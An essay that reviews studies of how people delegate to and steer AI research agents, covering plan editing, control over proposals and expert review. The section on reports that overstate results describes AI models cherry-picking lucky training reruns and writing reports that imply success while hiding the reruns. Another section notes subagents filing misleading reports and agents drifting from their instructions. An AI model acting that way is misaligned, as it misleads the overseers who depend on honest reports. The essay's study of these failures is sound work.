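In the lab, most participants gave every step to Cocoa's agent, partly out of curiosity and partly for lack of time. Seven of them then used Cocoa on their own projects for a week and kept more steps for themselves, such as close reading, strategic decisions and working out what was new about an idea. One participant often took the last step because it concerned the project's main innovation, and "no one has [done it] before so I don't trust the agent".

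Researchers may want to keep a step even when they trust the agent to do it. In earlier interviews, one told Feng and colleagues that ideas came from reading and tinkering, so handing these over would lose something even if the agent did them well. An agent that takes over the reading could also leave its user with less to contribute when judging the report.

### When help makes a good plan worse

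*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involving people improves an agent's results. The study randomly assigned 248 people, recruited online, to four groups. In one, the agent wrote and carried out a plan by itself. In the others, people could edit the plan, supervise its execution, or do both. Those supervising could approve each action, ask for a different one or specify one by hand.

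Every participant worked through six simulated everyday tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo and earned a small bonus for each good plan and correct result. The table shows how often the result was correct on three of the tasks and on average.

| Task | Agent alone | People supervised | People edited the plan | People did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
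| Set and change alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The plan for the currency task put both trades into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step. People could fix this by splitting the step beforehand, but those who saw only the execution had no way to add the missing trade. For the trip, the plan was fine, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People could prevent this by supervising the execution, but not by editing the plan. In both tasks, most people missed the mistake even at the stage where they could have corrected it.

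The alarm plan was already correct, and people who edited it made it significantly worse. Approving it unread would have done less harm. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one.

Whether editing pays therefore depends on how many plans are good to begin with. Suppose that editing always cost 20 percentage points on good plans, as it did for the alarms, and gained 10 on flawed ones, as it did for the currency trades. If *g* is the share of good plans, editing would help only when

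10 · (1 − *g*) > 20 · *g*,

that is, when fewer than a third of the plans are good. Two tasks are far too few to fix these numbers, but better agents do give a clumsy editor more to spoil.

Involvement didn't make people better judges of the plans either. On the three tasks where the agent's plan was flawed, between 3% and 27% of people, depending on the task and the group, had trust that matched the plan's quality. Most trusted the flawed plan. He and colleagues think the plans looked right because they were clearly laid out and covered most of the request.

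Feng and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that supervising an agent can significantly boost its performance. That was true only of the trip, one of the six tasks, and none of the differences in the overall averages was significant. The participants were also laypeople, and experts might spoil fewer good plans. The tasks were short errands, and the model is now very old, so a current agent would write fewer bad plans.

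### More control over a research idea

People may value control even when it doesn't improve the result. Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns Creativity and Who Does the Work?*, asked 54 researchers from many fields to develop a research proposal with AI agents, and gave each of them one of three levels of control. At every level, the researcher supplied keywords and chose and edited an initial idea. With low control, the agents did the rest. With medium control, the researcher could also select literature and request changes to whole sections. With intensive control, the researcher could edit any sentence and respond to the AI's criticisms.

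More control did not steadily increase how well people felt the system supported their creativity. Low and intensive control seemed to help in different ways, and each involved a different kind of effort. Researchers with low control found it easy to generate ideas, but described the ideas as mixed in quality and felt less mentally engaged in developing them.

At all three levels, people spent less effort coming up with ideas and more on checking them and working out what the system was doing. Comparing only writing time would leave out this work, which is still needed when the system writes the proposal.

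Ownership depended on more than control. People who called the proposal "human work" or "AI work" credited mainly one side, however much control they had, while those who called it "co-created" divided the credit in more varied ways. In interviews, some gave more weight to who had the original idea, and others to who did the writing or who was in charge. A hospital analyst might feel responsible for an investigation because they chose the question, even if an agent did everything else.

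These findings come from people's own reports, activity logs and interviews, so they provide little evidence about whether more control produced better proposals. After excluding three unusual responses, Liu and colleagues had only 17 people at each level. They had calculated that detecting a medium-sized difference would take 160 people in total, so the levels may differ in ways the study couldn't detect.

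### Six days, two rejections

The first of the four premises in the case for expert steering is that experts know something agents don't. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this premise in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike its training data.

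An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each of two questions, with $3,000 in model credit and separate computing resources for experiments. The original papers' authors set the questions without hinting at the answers, then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and reviewed the literature. The original researchers found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and close to their own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues trace the failure to five weaknesses. The last column of the table is a guess at who or what might have helped, not a finding of the study.

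| Weakness | What the agents did | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what makes publishable research | Relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data and treated weak negative results as findings | An expert who knows what evidence would be convincing |
| Uncreative responses to problems | Answered criticism with narrower claims and more caveats | An expert with a better idea |
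| Ineffective backtracking | In one run, ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never changed course in the 100 or so that remained | Anyone willing to order a fresh start |
| Poor awareness of resources | Finished with over half the model credit unspent | Software that keeps the agent working |
| Instruction drift | Cut short the exploration they had agreed to do and exceeded the page limit | Software that enforces the rules |

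Only the first two clearly require someone who knows the field. A project manager or a simple program might handle some of the others, leaving the expert more time for the science.

The agents also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the faults that the experts later found. For example, an AI reviewer called the traits in the persona study "hand-picked" before an expert wrote that they "appear hand-picked". But the AI reviews mixed fatal problems with minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. An expert might therefore help most by saying which criticisms matter, even when an AI reviewer has already made them.

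The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach to the question. Some of the team's core members disclose that they are known for doubting that self-improving AI is imminent. The team repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent system and found similar weaknesses, so quirks of the first system are a less likely explanation. The study still covers only two research questions, and newer models have come out since.

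### Reports that overstate the results

A person who reads only the final report has to trust that it is honest. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which trusting the report would have been a mistake. The research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way to train language models, and gave each up to 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Epoch then compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

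Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for the training slowdown it caused. It also seems to be copied from earlier techniques. Fable's method brought no improvement, yet both reports implied success.

Part of the trick was to repeat nearly identical training runs and benefit from the luckiest. If a useless method's scores vary around the old method's average with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat that average by about 1.5 points. Chart recommenders have the same multiple-comparisons problem, but here the transcripts show that the models knew what they were doing. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its own.

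Both reports also described their methods in detail without making clear that these were unoriginal, ineffective or both. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it. A log of every run would make checking easier, because a reader could see that the agent had picked the best of ten runs.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind. Their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the lead agents caught five false or misleading reports from the agents working under them. Epoch's agents had a score to beat, which may have led them to chase lucky runs, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure that this explains the different results. Someone who reads only an agent's report can't assume it will be as candid as the reports in Kirgis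 and colleagues' study or as misleading as those in Epoch's.

Newer models did better on Epoch's task but didn't fully solve it. They also appeared to have learned about the human method in training, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65% on average on a broader set of jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly. Those jobs range from graphic design to planning research projects, so the average doesn't show how much help the models would need with planning.

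### Would steering have helped?

In both studies, people set the task and judged the result, but no expert guided the research in between. Without matching runs that an expert did steer, nobody can say whether an expert would have rescued these projects, how much the guidance would have helped, or whether the agents would have followed it.

Kirgis and colleagues' smaller interventions give some reason for doubt. The agents explored too little in trial runs, so the team told them to spend longer exploring, but they still settled on an approach too soon. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The team also gave both agents an extra day, which one of them spent on a final experiment that failed. When the team asked for more readable papers, the agents rewrote them, but the experts still scored the papers 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity. These results show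 that an agent may not achieve what it is told to do, but none of the interventions was expert advice about the science, so they don't show that such advice would have failed.

The original authors were also unusually able to find faults, because they had spent months on the same questions. An expert steering a new investigation wouldn't know how it should turn out. In the tenth hour of the persona run, that expert would have had to decide whether a disappointing test meant the idea was wrong or the test was too small.

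He and colleagues did compare steered and unsteered runs, but on errands rather than research. Feng and colleagues cite a study by Schmidgall and colleagues in which an AI research system called Agent Laboratory produced significantly better work when people took part at each stage. That result supports steering, though a system built to take feedback between stages may be easier to steer than one that works alone for six days.

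A direct test would give agents the same questions, model and budget under three conditions. In the first, the agent would work alone. In the second, an expert would spend a fixed time steering it at set points. In the third, someone without the expertise would do the same, to separate the value of expert knowledge from the value of making the agent stop and reconsider. Reviewers would then grade all the papers without knowing which condition each came from.

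Such a test would be expensive. If 10% of unsteered papers and 30% of steered ones were good enough to accept, researchers would need about 60 papers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $3,000 of model credit per paper, three conditions would cost $540,000, not including experiments or the days experts need to review each paper. Researchers could probably detect a difference with fewer papers if reviewers gave detailed scores instead of a simple verdict.

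Researchers could start with a cheaper test, using hospital records with ten known features that could mislead an analysis, such as blank discharge dates that mean the patient was transferred. They could then count how many of these distort the agent's report when an analyst steers the goal, the plan, the steps or nothing.
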